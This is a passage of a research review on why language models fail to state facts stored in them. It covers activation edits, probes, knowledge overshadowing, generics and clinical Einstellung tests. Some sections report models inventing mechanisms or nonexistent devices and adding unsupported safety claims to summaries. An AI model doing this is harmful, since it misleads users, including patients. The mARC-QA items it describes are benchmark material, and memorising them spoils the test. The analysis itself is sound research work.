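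The edit can also fail predictably, because the vectors of similar words overlap and raising Lübeck also raises Berlin a little. If the edit took Lübeck to 12.5 but lifted Berlin from 11.5 to 12.9, the model would still answer Berlin. Ruscio and Thompson calculated the rival answer's remaining lead before making each edit. In the eight main models, they predicted that the rival would stay ahead in 7–16% of failures, and the edit corrected none of those. In the Qwen3 family, the share of failures that the edit did correct ranged from 47% at 0.6 billion parameters to 85% at 14 billion.

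Failures were harder to repair when the right answer could be read inside the model. Ruscio and Thompson paired these readable failures with unreadable ones that had similar initial margins. The readable ones recovered less often in all eight main models, by 7 to 16 points, and the difference was statistically clear in five. An answer that can be decoded halfway through the calculation is therefore not necessarily close to being given.

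With the edit applied during generation, the models began with the right token in 83–93% of failures but completed a correct answer in only 31–38%. If the first token of "Lübeck" were just "L", for example, the model could continue with "eipzig". The selection margin thus explains how an answer starts, but many errors arise later.

These figures come from a revised version of the study, which first appeared in March 2026. The original code rescaled the final state twice. In a check on 50 questions per model, the distorted state gave the same top token as the model in only 16–88% of cases, compared with 96–100% after the correction. Agreement was lowest in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The first version claimed that raising the answer almost never worked in that model. The revised recovery rate is 90.7%, but the prompts and the set of failures also changed. Ruscio and Thompson withdrew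 their earlier division of models into two types.

### What a successful phrasing supplies

The models answered some questions correctly under one prompt format and incorrectly under another, even though only the labels and instructions around the question changed, such as "Q" and "A" instead of "Question" and "Answer". A search through 500 questions found 18 to 45 such cases in each of the eight main models, or 4–9%. WikiProfile's averages would not reveal them.

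These pairs allow a test in which the experimenters don't raise the right token directly. Ruscio and Thompson took the state from the successful prompt at the point where it enters the last quarter of the layers, put it into the failing run, and let the model finish. The right token then ranked first in 56–89% of the failing prompts, compared with 0–12% when the state came from a successful prompt about a different fact. The successful format had therefore produced something specific to the fact, not just a general tendency to answer.

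Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the state at one position. Replacing only the late MLP outputs recovered 50–90% of the failing prompts, compared with 0–10% for a different fact. Replacing the late attention outputs gave weaker and less consistent results. But replacing a block of middle layers often worked as well as replacing the late MLPs, so the experiment does not show where the support first arises. There were also few pairs, and some of the ranges above are based on about 20 cases in a model.

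### Measuring hidden knowledge with a probe

Before his work on thinking, Gekhman had already tried to measure how much more models know than they express. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact by ranking. They take a set of possible answers, form every pair of a right and a wrong one, and calculate

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer has the higher score}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

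The score is external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it may use intermediate states. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average $K$ than every external one. The internal score came from a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in a state, trained to tell right answers from wrong ones.

One question in the study asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Google's Gemma 2 gave a probability of 76% to "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. It never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. The two right and four wrong candidate answers formed eight pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. The probability of generating each answer was higher for the right one in three pairs. The probability that the model would call an answer correct when asked was higher for the right one in five.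 The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly.

Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best external score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 7.2% of questions, the model produced no right answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked every right answer above every wrong one.

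The main objection is that the probe may contribute knowledge of its own. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the concern that a probe's accuracy may reveal more about the probe than about the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes testing probes on arbitrary labels that they can learn only by memorising, and the randomized-label control follows a similar idea. Gekhman and colleagues used a linear probe and removed overlaps between its training and test questions, so it could hardly have memorised the answers.

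The probe could still have learned general signs of a right answer. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes that read another model's states generally did about as well as probes that read the model's own, apparently because models tend to fail on the same questions. On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. *Inside-Out* avoids part of this problem because it ranks answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty is the same for all of them.

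The wording of the answers is harder to rule out as an explanation. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that ten features of an answer's visible text could match or beat probes in the usual setting, where a model generates answers and a probe judges them. The training data in *Inside-Out* could contain such cues, because every right answer matched the reference wording, while the wrong ones came from sampling that deliberately favoured unlikely tokens. The probe may have partly learned what a tidy database entry looks like, and the researchers added the reference answer in that form when the model had not produced it.

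Villuri and colleagues also show that a model's answers can make knowledge seem hidden when it is already present in the output logits. A small Qwen model answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed from its premises, although the correct answer was "no" for half of them. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but the gap between the model's own "yes" and "no" logits also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.89. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. A constant bias toward "yes" would not by itself explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because adding the same amount to every score does not change the ranking of answers.

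Even a good probe has limited practical value if the model never generates the right answer. When Gekhman and colleagues used their probe to choose among 1,000 generated answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they added the reference answer to the candidates wherever it was missing. Asking the Volvo question again would not have helped either, because most replies would have named BMW.

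## Common facts that crowd out rare ones

The question about the Volvo B58 contains a word that rules out BMW, yet Gemma 2 strongly favoured BMW, much as if the question had mentioned only "B58". The error fits a pattern that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call knowledge overshadowing. A prompt combines a common part $A$ with a rarer condition $B$, and the model answers as though $B$ were absent:

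$$p(y \mid A, B) \approx p(y \mid A)$$

Researchers first looked for this pattern in OLMo, an open model whose training text is public, so that they could count how often each combination of gender and profession occurred. When they asked for outstanding male nurses, OLMo's list included a woman. The training text paired nurses with women 112,177 times and with men 5,124 times. When they asked for female AI scientists, the list included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The text paired AI scientists with men 431 times and never with women, so the model may have had little to recall. The paper prints only five such prompts, which illustrate the effect but can't show how common it is.

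### From an example to a ratio

The main example in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", which a model completed with "Kim Jong Un". Kim is famous and North Korean, but he is a politician, so the word "singer" should have excluded him.

Suppose the training text contains $m$ statements in which the shared words $X$ ("A famous … in North Korea is") and a common condition $a$, such as "politician", lead to Kim. It also contains $n$ statements in which the same words and the rare condition $b$, "singer", lead to a singer. If $Y_a$ is the answer "Kim Jong Un", the recall rate RR and the hallucination rate HR are

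$$\text{RR} = p(Y_a \mid X, a) \qquad \text{HR} = p(Y_a \mid X, b) \qquad R = \frac{\text{HR}}{\text{RR}}$$

If a model correctly names Kim for 90% of prompts about a politician and wrongly names Kim for 45% of prompts about a singer, its relative hallucination rate $R$ is 45% divided by 90%, or 0.5. Dividing by the recall rate, here 90%, accounts for models that haven't fully learned the common answer.

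Two further quantities describe the imbalance. Relative popularity, $P = m/n$, compares the two kinds of statement across the training text. Relative length compares the whole prompt with the part that matters:

$$L = \frac{\text{length of } X + \text{length of } b}{\text{length of } b} = \frac{6 + 1}{1} = 7$$

Length is counted in tokens, and "singer" is one token of seven. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect of length with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When they asked about putting a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, the model correctly gave a 0% chance of finding it alive. When they described the box at greater length and kept the single word "dead", it answered 50%, which is the answer for the original thought experiment, where the cat starts out alive.

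### The log-linear law

The law states that $R$ rises in a straight line with the logarithm of popularity, length and model size $S$:

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c} \qquad R(L) = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_c} \qquad R(S) = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

The Greek letters and the quantities with a subscript $c$ are constants to be fitted. Each of the three lines describes one factor with the other two held fixed, so the law doesn't specify how the factors combine.

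To fit it, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on statements made of randomly drawn tokens, which have no meaning that could help a model guess. This also let them know exactly how often each statement occurred. They varied $P$ from 2 to 100 and $L$ from 1 to 100, and used models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters. The training set was tiny by commercial standards, at 19.6 million tokens according to the paper's text or 1.96 million according to one of its tables.

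The paper's text gives no values for the constants, but the 2024 experiments on similar random statements allow a rough fit. For Pythia-410M, a small open model with 410 million parameters, the line closest to the four published rates is approximately

$$R = 36.1 \times \log_{10}\frac{P}{0.22}$$

| Common statements per rare one | Measured rate | Rate on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57.4% | 59.8% |
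| 25 | 76.3% | 74.2% |
| 50 | 88.8% | 85.1% |
| 100 | 92.4% | 95.9% |

For a ratio of 25, for example, 25 / 0.22 is about 114. The logarithm of that is 2.06, and multiplying by 36.1 gives 74.2%. Each doubling of the ratio adds about 11 points. The line fits within 4 points, but it can't hold at much higher ratios. At 1,000 to 1 it would reach 132%, which would mean the model gave the common answer more often to the wrong prompts than to the right ones. The measured rates already flatten towards 100%.

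Zhang and colleagues then used their lines to predict error rates in existing models that they fine-tuned, or trained further, on invented facts in ordinary English. One set of statements gave Dubai as the location of five events and Istanbul as the location of a sixth. On average, the predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual rate. That is surprisingly accurate given the 2024 results, in which Pythia-410M at a ratio of 10 had an error rate of 57.4% on random tokens, 30.4% on questions about places and 16.5% on questions about dates. A single line could not have predicted all three rates, so while the general shape may carry over from random tokens to English, the constants probably have to change with the task.

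### How true statements lead to a false answer

Every statement in these training sets was correct. The penalty that models minimise in training explains the errors. Suppose ten common statements and one rare one share certain words. A model that has learned what usually follows those words, but not the difference between the conditions, gets its lowest average penalty, 0.30, by giving the common answer a probability of 10/11, or 91%. Learning to tell the conditions apart could reduce the penalty to zero, an improvement of 0.30 per statement. With 100 common statements to one rare one, the possible improvement is only 0.06, so the pressure on the weights to register the rare condition is much weaker.

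By the same calculation, a model in this state gives the common answer to a rare prompt with 91% probability, so its intrinsic confidence in the wrong answer is high.

Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as over-generalisation and support it with a bound from learning theory on the model's error for the common knowledge:

$$\text{error on new text} \lesssim \text{error on training text} + 2\mu\,\mathfrak{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

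Here $\mathfrak{R}$ measures how easily this type of model could fit random noise, $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and $\mu$ measures how strongly the penalty reacts to a change in the model's scores. More common statements make the last term smaller, and longer shared text makes $\mu$ smaller. Both help the model apply the common pattern to new prompts, including, according to the paper, prompts where it doesn't belong. The bound covers only the common knowledge, so it is consistent with the errors observed on rare prompts but does not predict their rate.

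Zhang and colleagues' 2024 experiments offer more direct evidence. When they increased weight decay, a training setting that pulls the weights towards zero and usually helps a model generalise, the hallucination rate rose. But weight decay may also make individual exceptions harder to store, so the result doesn't show that generalisation was the cause.

### Larger models and longer training

Both papers claim that common knowledge overshadows rare knowledge more in larger models. The proposed reason is that larger models compress their training text more efficiently and so merge rare patterns into common ones. If so, using a larger model would make these errors worse, although WikiProfile found that larger models store and recall more facts overall.

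The published figures only modestly support this claim. In the 2024 experiments on random tokens, the rate averaged over four ratios was 77.3% for the 160-million-parameter Pythia, 78.4% for the 1.4-billion version, which is almost nine times as large, and 82.1% for the 2.8-billion version. Only Llama 2 and Mistral had clearly higher rates, around 90%, and they differ from Pythia in more than size.

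An independent follow-up raises a more serious difficulty. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models on the same kind of random statements but measured the relative hallucination rate after every pass through the data. The rate often climbed to nearly 100% early on and then fell to 0%. Larger models peaked sooner and recovered faster. On this evidence, overshadowing is a phase of training, so the result of a study that measures it only once will depend on when training stopped.

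Huang and colleagues attribute the two phases to a change in how much of the total penalty comes from rare statements. At first, common statements contribute most of it, so the weights change mainly to fit them. Once the model has learned those, errors on rare statements make up much of the remaining penalty, and further training corrects them. During the recovery, some attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention component, began to focus on the token that distinguished the two conditions.

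In Huang and colleagues' runs, a higher ratio of common to rare statements shortened the overshadowed phase. This seems to contradict the law, but they kept the total amount of data fixed, so a higher ratio also left fewer rare statements to learn. Larger datasets slowed the recovery. Huang and colleagues suggest that commercial models, trained on trillions of varied tokens, never get far enough in learning many rare facts to recover from the overshadowing. This is plausible, since a model trained repeatedly on a few million tokens can memorise every exception among them. However, nobody has followed the process in a model of commercial size.

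### Deleting a word to find out whether it matters

The definition of overshadowing suggests a test. If "singer" has no effect on the answer, deleting it should leave the model's probabilities almost unchanged. Zhang and colleagues remove one token at a time from a prompt $X$ to form a shortened prompt $X'$, and compare the probability of each plausible next token $y$ with and without the deleted word:

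$$\log \frac{p(y \mid X)}{p(y \mid X')}$$

A ratio near zero means deleting the word made almost no difference to that token. The method combines the ratios into one score, adjusted for tokens that are plausible only when the word is present, and uses it to predict an error before the model writes anything. An unchanged distribution doesn't prove an error, though. Deleting "famous" from the North Korean prompt may also change little, because that word rarely affects the answer.

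The 2024 version of the test had F1 scores from 42% to 84% across datasets and models. An F1 score is high only if most of the test's alarms are correct and it also catches most errors. The 2025 version predicted 18–43% of hallucinations in ordinary-language tasks with Llama 2 and Mistral. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked the models whether they were confident in the answer they were about to give, the replies predicted at most 5.3% of hallucinations.

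### Subtracting the common answer

The remedy, CoDA (contrastive decoding to amplify overshadowed knowledge), uses the same comparison to choose the answer. Once the test has identified an overshadowed word, the program ranks tokens by how much that word raises their probability:

$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid X) - \log p(y \mid X')$$

Suppose the full prompt gives Kim Jong Un a probability of 60% and an actual singer 20%, and removing the word "singer" changes these to 80% and 4%. If each name is one token, Kim's score is ln(0.60/0.80) = −0.29 and the singer's is ln(0.20/0.04) = 1.61, so the program picks the singer. An absurd token could also win if the word raised its probability by a large factor but left it very low. The method therefore considers only tokens with at least 1% of the top token's probability, which is 0.6% in this example.

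Ruscio and Thompson tried a correction similar to CoDA's, but it rarely produced the right answer. They removed the advantage that frequent words have across many prompts, whereas CoDA subtracts the advantage that an answer gets from the rest of the same prompt.

Zhang and colleagues tested CoDA on three datasets. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers when the program always picks the most probable token and when it uses CoDA.

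| Dataset | Task | Llama-2-7B-chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap (proverbs) | End a well-known proverb with a specified unusual word | 28.8 → 41.9 | 31.3 → 42.5 |
| NQ-Swap | Answer from a document in which the correct name has been replaced | 8.5 → 26.8 | 12.6 → 27.7 |
| Overshadow (time) | Date an invented event | 41.4 → 65.0 | 39.5 → 61.2 |
| Overshadow (synthetic) | Complete a random statement | 20.8 → 46.8 | 21.6 → 49.5 |

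The gains are large, but the models still failed most of the proverb and document tasks. Both tasks supply the unusual information in the prompt, so they test whether a model follows its prompt over its memory, not whether it can recall a rare fact from its weights.

The random statements are better evidence of what the model has stored. A high $R$ alone can't distinguish a rare fact the model stored but didn't output from one it never learned, because the model would give the common answer in both cases. But a model can't guess a randomly drawn token, so when CoDA raises accuracy on these statements from 20.8% to 46.8%, the additional correct answers must come from traces of the statements in the weights.

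Subtraction can't amplify a rare fact when no trace of it remains. With an earlier version of the method, Zhang and colleagues reduced Llama 2's hallucination rate on random statements by a relative 32% at a ratio of 10, but by only 14% at a ratio of 100, where 82.6% of the answers were still wrong. Any user could try repeating the rare condition in the prompt, but this made little difference and sometimes increased the errors.

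One of the methods compared with CoDA samples several answers and selects the most consistent one. It did not help much either, and in 9 of 14 comparisons it did worse than picking the most probable token, as one would expect if the samples mostly repeat the common answer. CoDA slightly changed Llama 2's accuracy on general tests. Accuracy fell from 42.7% to 41.2% on MMLU, which covers a broad range of academic subjects, and rose from 22.1% to 24.3% on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries.

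### Beyond invented data

No one has tested the law itself on a leading commercial model. That would require counts of common and rare statements in its training text, which developers don't publish. But studies of natural text support parts of the account.

Academic citations can roughly substitute for those counts, because a much-cited paper appears in many reference lists. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the accuracy of generated references rose linearly with the logarithm of the citation count, then levelled off at about 1,200 citations. Even for highly cited papers, the model sometimes merged records with similar titles and authors. Similarly, in the 2025 overshadowing paper, DeepSeek-V3 credited a lesser-known paper on scaling laws to Kaplan, an author of the famous one. Citation counts test only part of the law, because they measure how common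 a fact is but not how far a rival outnumbers it.

A model may give a wrong reference even when the right one is stored in its weights. In *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), GPT-4o could almost never name who wrote papers with at most two citations. But when it had to pick the right author list from four, with the other three naming teams from the same field, it scored 79% after a correction for guessing. It may sometimes have matched the paper's topic to a team's usual work without having stored the author list, but it couldn't have scored so high without some stored information about the authors.

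Overshadowing probably accounts for few errors on obscure subjects, because models often haven't learned a strong association that could mislead them. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divided Llama 3's wrong answers into those that followed a learned association with the subject and those that didn't. The first kind made up 14% of all answers about the most popular subjects and 1% about the least popular. The second kind made up 34% and 94%.

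Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on newer commercial models in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, added a fact that excluded one of them, and asked the models which scientist was meant. In a simplified example, the description fits both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, except that it says the physicist did not formulate special relativity. A model may still answer "Einstein" because the theory is so closely associated with him. The prompt states the deciding condition, unlike in the car wash question discussed in a later section.

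Hu and colleagues also prove that the more frequent association wins in their mathematical model of such choices. But the proof assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two candidates, which is close to assuming that the model ignores the condition. The experiment is more informative. Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many of the errors occurred even though the same model answered correctly when asked about each relevant fact separately.

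## General rules whose exceptions are left out

The prompts in the overshadowing experiments named the rare condition, but a user who asks whether birds can fly doesn't name one. "Birds fly" is a good answer to that question even though penguins don't. Linguists call such a sentence a generic, meaning that it makes a claim about a kind without a word such as "all", "most" or "some". Generics are common in science writing and medical advice, and they don't show how many cases fit the rule or which ones break it. A model can therefore leave out an exception without stating anything false, and the reader may apply the rule where it fails.

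### Why "birds fly" is acceptable

People judge a generic by more than how many members of the kind fit it. They accept "Lions have manes" but not "Lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. They also accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria", although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes do, as Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues note in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024).

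In 2022, Ryu, Yang and Park asked people to rate 84 generics. For those that ascribe a property to a kind, they fitted a formula, which Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, reproduced from the published ratings:

$$A = -1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C - 0.01\,(P \times C)$$

The acceptability $A$ of a generic runs from −3 (definitely reject) to +3 (definitely accept). Prevalence $P$, from 0 to 100, is how likely a member of the kind is to have the property. Cue validity $C$, from −3 to +3, is how strongly the property points to this kind over similar ones. A mane points strongly to a lion, but being male doesn't. When $C$ is 2, raising $P$ from 10 to 90 raises $A$ from 0.7 to 2.3. When $C$ is −1, it raises $A$ from −2.5 to 1.5. A generic about a distinctive property is therefore acceptable even when few members have the property, but an undistinctive property has to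 be common. Prevalence and cue validity account for 55% of the variation in people's ratings.

Because a generic tolerates exceptions, it supports only a provisional conclusion about any one bird. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use the stock example of Tweety. Someone who knows only that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird may reasonably conclude that Tweety flies, but should drop the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Deductive logic doesn't allow this. If a conclusion $\varphi$ follows from a set of premises $\Gamma$, it still follows after any further premises $\Delta$ are added:

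$$\text{if } \Gamma \vdash \varphi \text{ then } \Gamma \cup \Delta \vdash \varphi$$

In default reasoning, a more specific rule overrides a more general one, so "penguins don't fly" overrides "birds fly". An exception affects only its own case, so learning that Tweety is a penguin gives no reason to doubt that a neighbour's canary flies. "Birds fly" supports "Tweety flies" less strongly than "all birds fly" does, so a model that treats the two rules alike will be too sure of the conclusion when it reasons from "birds fly".

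### Three ways to miss an exception

Suppose a user asks how to stop a kiwi from escaping from a pen, and the model recommends a net over the top because birds can fly out. Kiwis can't fly. The same bad advice could come from three different failures:

| Failure | How it would show |
|---|---|
| The exception is not known | Asked directly, the model answers that kiwis can fly |
| The exception is known but not raised | Asked directly, the model answers that kiwis can't fly, but its advice about the pen never mentions this |
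| The exception is raised but not applied | The advice mentions that kiwis are flightless and still recommends a net to stop them flying out |

If the model knows the relevant fact but doesn't mention it, the problem resembles the recall failures in WikiProfile, and a reminder in the prompt may be enough. A reminder won't help if the model has already mentioned the fact and ignored it. The answer would sound equally certain to the user in both cases.

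To tell these failures apart, a researcher needs at least to ask a model directly about the exception and give the same model a separate task where the exception matters, but few experiments include both.

### Producing exceptions on request

Early work treated exceptions as data missing from knowledge bases of everyday facts, which contained many generics, such as "Birds can fly", but few of the exceptions to them. In *Penguins Don't Fly*, Allaway, Hwang and colleagues (2022) built a program to generate exceptions. For each of about 650 generics, it gathered subtypes, such as penguins and sparrows, from the knowledge base ConceptNet and the language model GPT-3. It then used a template to turn the generic into an opening such as "Penguins can't", and had the smaller GPT-2 complete it with "fly" or a related word. Filters trained on human judgements discarded false or irrelevant completions.

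The program produced 6,297 exceptions and 12,562 examples that fit their rule. Human judges' acceptance rate was 12.8 percentage points higher for its output than for GPT-3's unaided attempts. This shows that models of that period could help supply exceptions under close guidance. The judges scored only what the program produced, so the result doesn't show how many exceptions the models lacked. It also doesn't show whether a model would have mentioned penguins on its own, since the template often supplied the subtype.

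According to Abassy and colleagues, a 2024 follow-up by Allaway and others on how models use exceptions found that models stretched generics into universal claims and struggled with exceptions. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues looked for signs of such stretching by putting "all", "most" or "some" in front of generics from ordinary web text and recording which word made the rest of the sentence most predictable to the model. For "Tigers have stripes", for example, they compared the probability of "stripes" after "All tigers have", "Most tigers have" and "Some tigers have". In three models from the company Mistral, the rest of the sentence was most predictable after "all" for about 40% of the generics, after "most" for about another 40%, and after "some" for about 18%.

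The high figure for "all" fits the idea that models read generics too broadly, but it isn't an error rate, because some generics, such as "Beetles are insects", have no exceptions. The researchers had not labelled which generics have exceptions.

### Applying an exception that the prompt supplies

Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested default reasoning in August 2025 on 28 models, released mostly in 2023 and 2024. They took 20 patterns of inference from the research literature, wrote 20 examples of most of them, and asked the models to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the conclusion could reasonably be drawn. On the 15 patterns that experts do not dispute, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5% and an early version of GPT-4 scored 93.5%. Seven models scored close to chance and three far below it.

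The strong scores probably don't come from memorised facts about birds. When Kirkpatrick and Sterken replaced the real kinds with invented ones, such as "zarpies", the pattern of answers hardly changed. The models also usually respected explicit exceptions. In 87% of cases on average, the models declined to conclude that Tweety flies when given the premises that birds fly, Tweety is a bird and Tweety doesn't fly.

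They did much worse at telling a provisional conclusion from a certain one. The percentages below are averages over all 28 models for examples like Tweety's.

| Premise | Question | Right answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds fly | Can we reasonably infer that Tweety flies? | Yes | 80.5% |
| Birds fly | Does it deductively follow that Tweety flies? | No | 25.1% |
| All birds fly | Does it deductively follow that Tweety flies? | Yes | 74.8% |

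Only two answers were possible, so the models answered "yes" about 75% of the time in the second row, the same rate as in the third. As a group, they did not distinguish between "birds fly" and "all birds fly". Kirkpatrick and Sterken acknowledge that a general tendency to answer "yes" may explain part of this. The models could also have read the technical word "deductively" loosely.

Asking the models to reason step by step often lowered their accuracy. Among those that had scored above 75%, accuracy fell by an average of 11 points, although both versions of GPT-4o improved. In some of the wrong answers, the models argued as if an exception refuted the generic, which is like deciding that because penguins can't fly, "birds fly" is no reason to think a canary can. None of the 28 models was trained to reason before answering, so newer models may not show the same drop.

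The prompt contained every fact needed for an answer, so this experiment can reveal only failures to apply exceptions. A model could score 100% and still never mention penguins unless the prompt did.

### Accepting a rule because it is true

Abassy and colleagues asked in October 2026 why models accept generics. They had twelve models, two of them reasoning models, rate the 84 generics that people had already rated and 732 more from ordinary text. Each model rated acceptability, prevalence and cue validity separately. The models' acceptability ratings depended on their prevalence and cue validity ratings roughly as Ryu's formula predicts, though less clearly than people's did. Most of the larger models also rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do, although most Canadians are right-handed.

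But prevalence and cue validity accounted for only 3–42% of the variation, depending on the model, in ratings of the property generics that people had also rated. The model's judgement of whether a statement was factually accurate had the largest weight in almost every case. Its separate judgement of whether the statement claimed more than was warranted had less weight, and in several models it added nothing once accuracy was taken into account.

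The researchers then altered the internal states of six smaller models. Moving a state a fixed distance in the direction associated with accuracy raised the acceptability rating by 0.6 to 2.5 points on the seven-point scale, while moving it in a random direction changed the rating by about 0.1 points at most.

These results suggest that a model may leave out an exception because it mostly checks whether the rule is true, and a generic can be true despite its exceptions. They don't establish which failure is responsible. A model that accepts "Lions have manes" but rates the prevalence of manes below 100 has registered that some lions lack one, but it wasn't asked which lions those are or given a task where the answer would matter.

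### A medical test where the usual answer is wrong

In medicine, applying the usual rule to an unusual patient can do harm. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions written to tempt the test taker into this mistake. The questions exploit the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution gets in the way of a better one. To limit errors from missing knowledge, the researchers kept only questions that at least two of three physicians considered reasonable for someone finishing medical school.

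One question describes a lethargic 40-year-old who takes warfarin and aspirin, two drugs that hinder clotting. This would normally raise the suspicion of bleeding in the brain. But the patient has "Nobrain syndrome", an invented condition, and has no brain, so a test of electrical activity in the brain lacks the expected rhythm. The right answer is to ask for more of the patient's history. The other options are two kinds of brain scan, a repeat of the electrical test, and treatment to reverse the warfarin.

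Kim and colleagues printed GPT-4o's reply in an earlier version of the paper. The reply recommended reversing the warfarin because the patient might have a haemorrhage inside the skull, and never mentioned the missing brain. OpenAI's o1, which is trained to think, made a different kind of error on a question about a boy with no left arm and a right arm amputated below the elbow. It noted that this made his blood pressure reading unreliable, then recommended repeating it on his forehead, citing specialised cuffs for the purpose that don't exist.

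Five physicians averaged 66% on the test. The best models of late 2024 and early 2025 were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. Most others scored below 50%, and several did no better than guessing.

To measure intrinsic confidence, Kim and colleagues put each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and counted how often the answers agreed. They compared this agreement with the outcomes using the Brier score:

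$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

$c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A model that gives the same wrong answer all 15 times has a confidence of 1 and gets the maximum penalty for that question, which is 1. If its most frequent answer is wrong but appears only six times, the confidence is 0.4 and the penalty is 0.16. The leading models were overconfident by this measure, and smaller models were more so.

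Some of the 100 questions may have been flawed, since at least three of the five physicians answered 20 of them wrongly. DeepSeek-R1 was right in at least 11 of its 15 attempts on nine of these 20, and in at most four attempts on eight. Kim and colleagues argue that flawed questions would have produced more mixed results. That holds for ambiguous questions, but an error in the answer key would also make a good model look consistently wrong. Kim and colleagues inspected the eight questions and found no systematic flaw. They label these cases "confidently incorrect", but the label depends only on how rarely the model was right, so its wrong answers may have been spread over several options.

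Newer models have largely closed the gap. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, January 2026) reports a second round by the same group. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75%, and GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a reasoning version of Grok 4 did about as well as the physicians. Models without trained reasoning still did poorly. The newer models' confidence also matched their accuracy better, though they were still somewhat overconfident. On the 20 questions that most physicians missed, Claude was reliably right on 55% and reliably wrong on 25%.

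The comparison is less exact than it looks because the average comes from only five physicians, with an uncertainty range of 55% to 75%, and because the questions have been public since February 2025, so later models may have been trained on them. Still, Shidara and colleagues show GPT-5.1 rejecting the forehead reading that o1 had recommended, and the gains are large enough that inflexible reasoning can't be a fixed limit of language models. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* had argued for something close to such a limit in August 2025. It found that models repeatedly failed at four kinds of clinical inference even when they had the relevant knowledge, and it traced the failures to how models represent information.

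### Whether the model noticed the decisive fact

Like the Tweety examples, the mARC-QA questions state the unusual fact. A wrong answer therefore shows that the model did not act on the fact, but not whether it overlooked the fact or considered it and set it aside. The model's written reasoning may indicate which happened. *MedEinst* (2026), another medical test built on the Einstellung effect, sorted the failures of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and the smaller QwQ-32B by how each model's reasoning treated the decisive evidence.

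In some failures, the contradictory evidence was missing from the model's reasoning, as in GPT-4o's reply about the patient without a brain. In others, the evidence appeared in the reasoning, but the model kept the most likely diagnosis without testing it properly. Advanced models such as GPT-5 sometimes invented a medical mechanism to make the evidence fit. For the patient without a brain, a model might suppose that some brain tissue had survived and could bleed.

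An invented explanation is probably the hardest of these errors for a user to catch, because the reply mentions the exception and the model appears to have taken it into account. But written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reached its answer, and may include facts that had no effect on the answer and omit some that did.

### Summaries that widen a finding

A research result is also limited to the people, dose, duration and comparison studied. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined whether models keep these limits when they summarise a paper. In one trial, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were already taking metformin or basal insulin. Llama 3.3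 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in youths with type 2 diabetes. Its summary left out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a claim of safety that was not in the trial's conclusion.

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 were of abstracts, drawn from 100 in general science journals and 100 in medical ones, and 600 were of full medical articles. They coded a text as generalised if its stated results included at least one of the following:

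- a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective", in place of a claim about the people studied
- a result in the present tense, where a past tense would tie it to the study
- a recommendation to act, where the finding only described something

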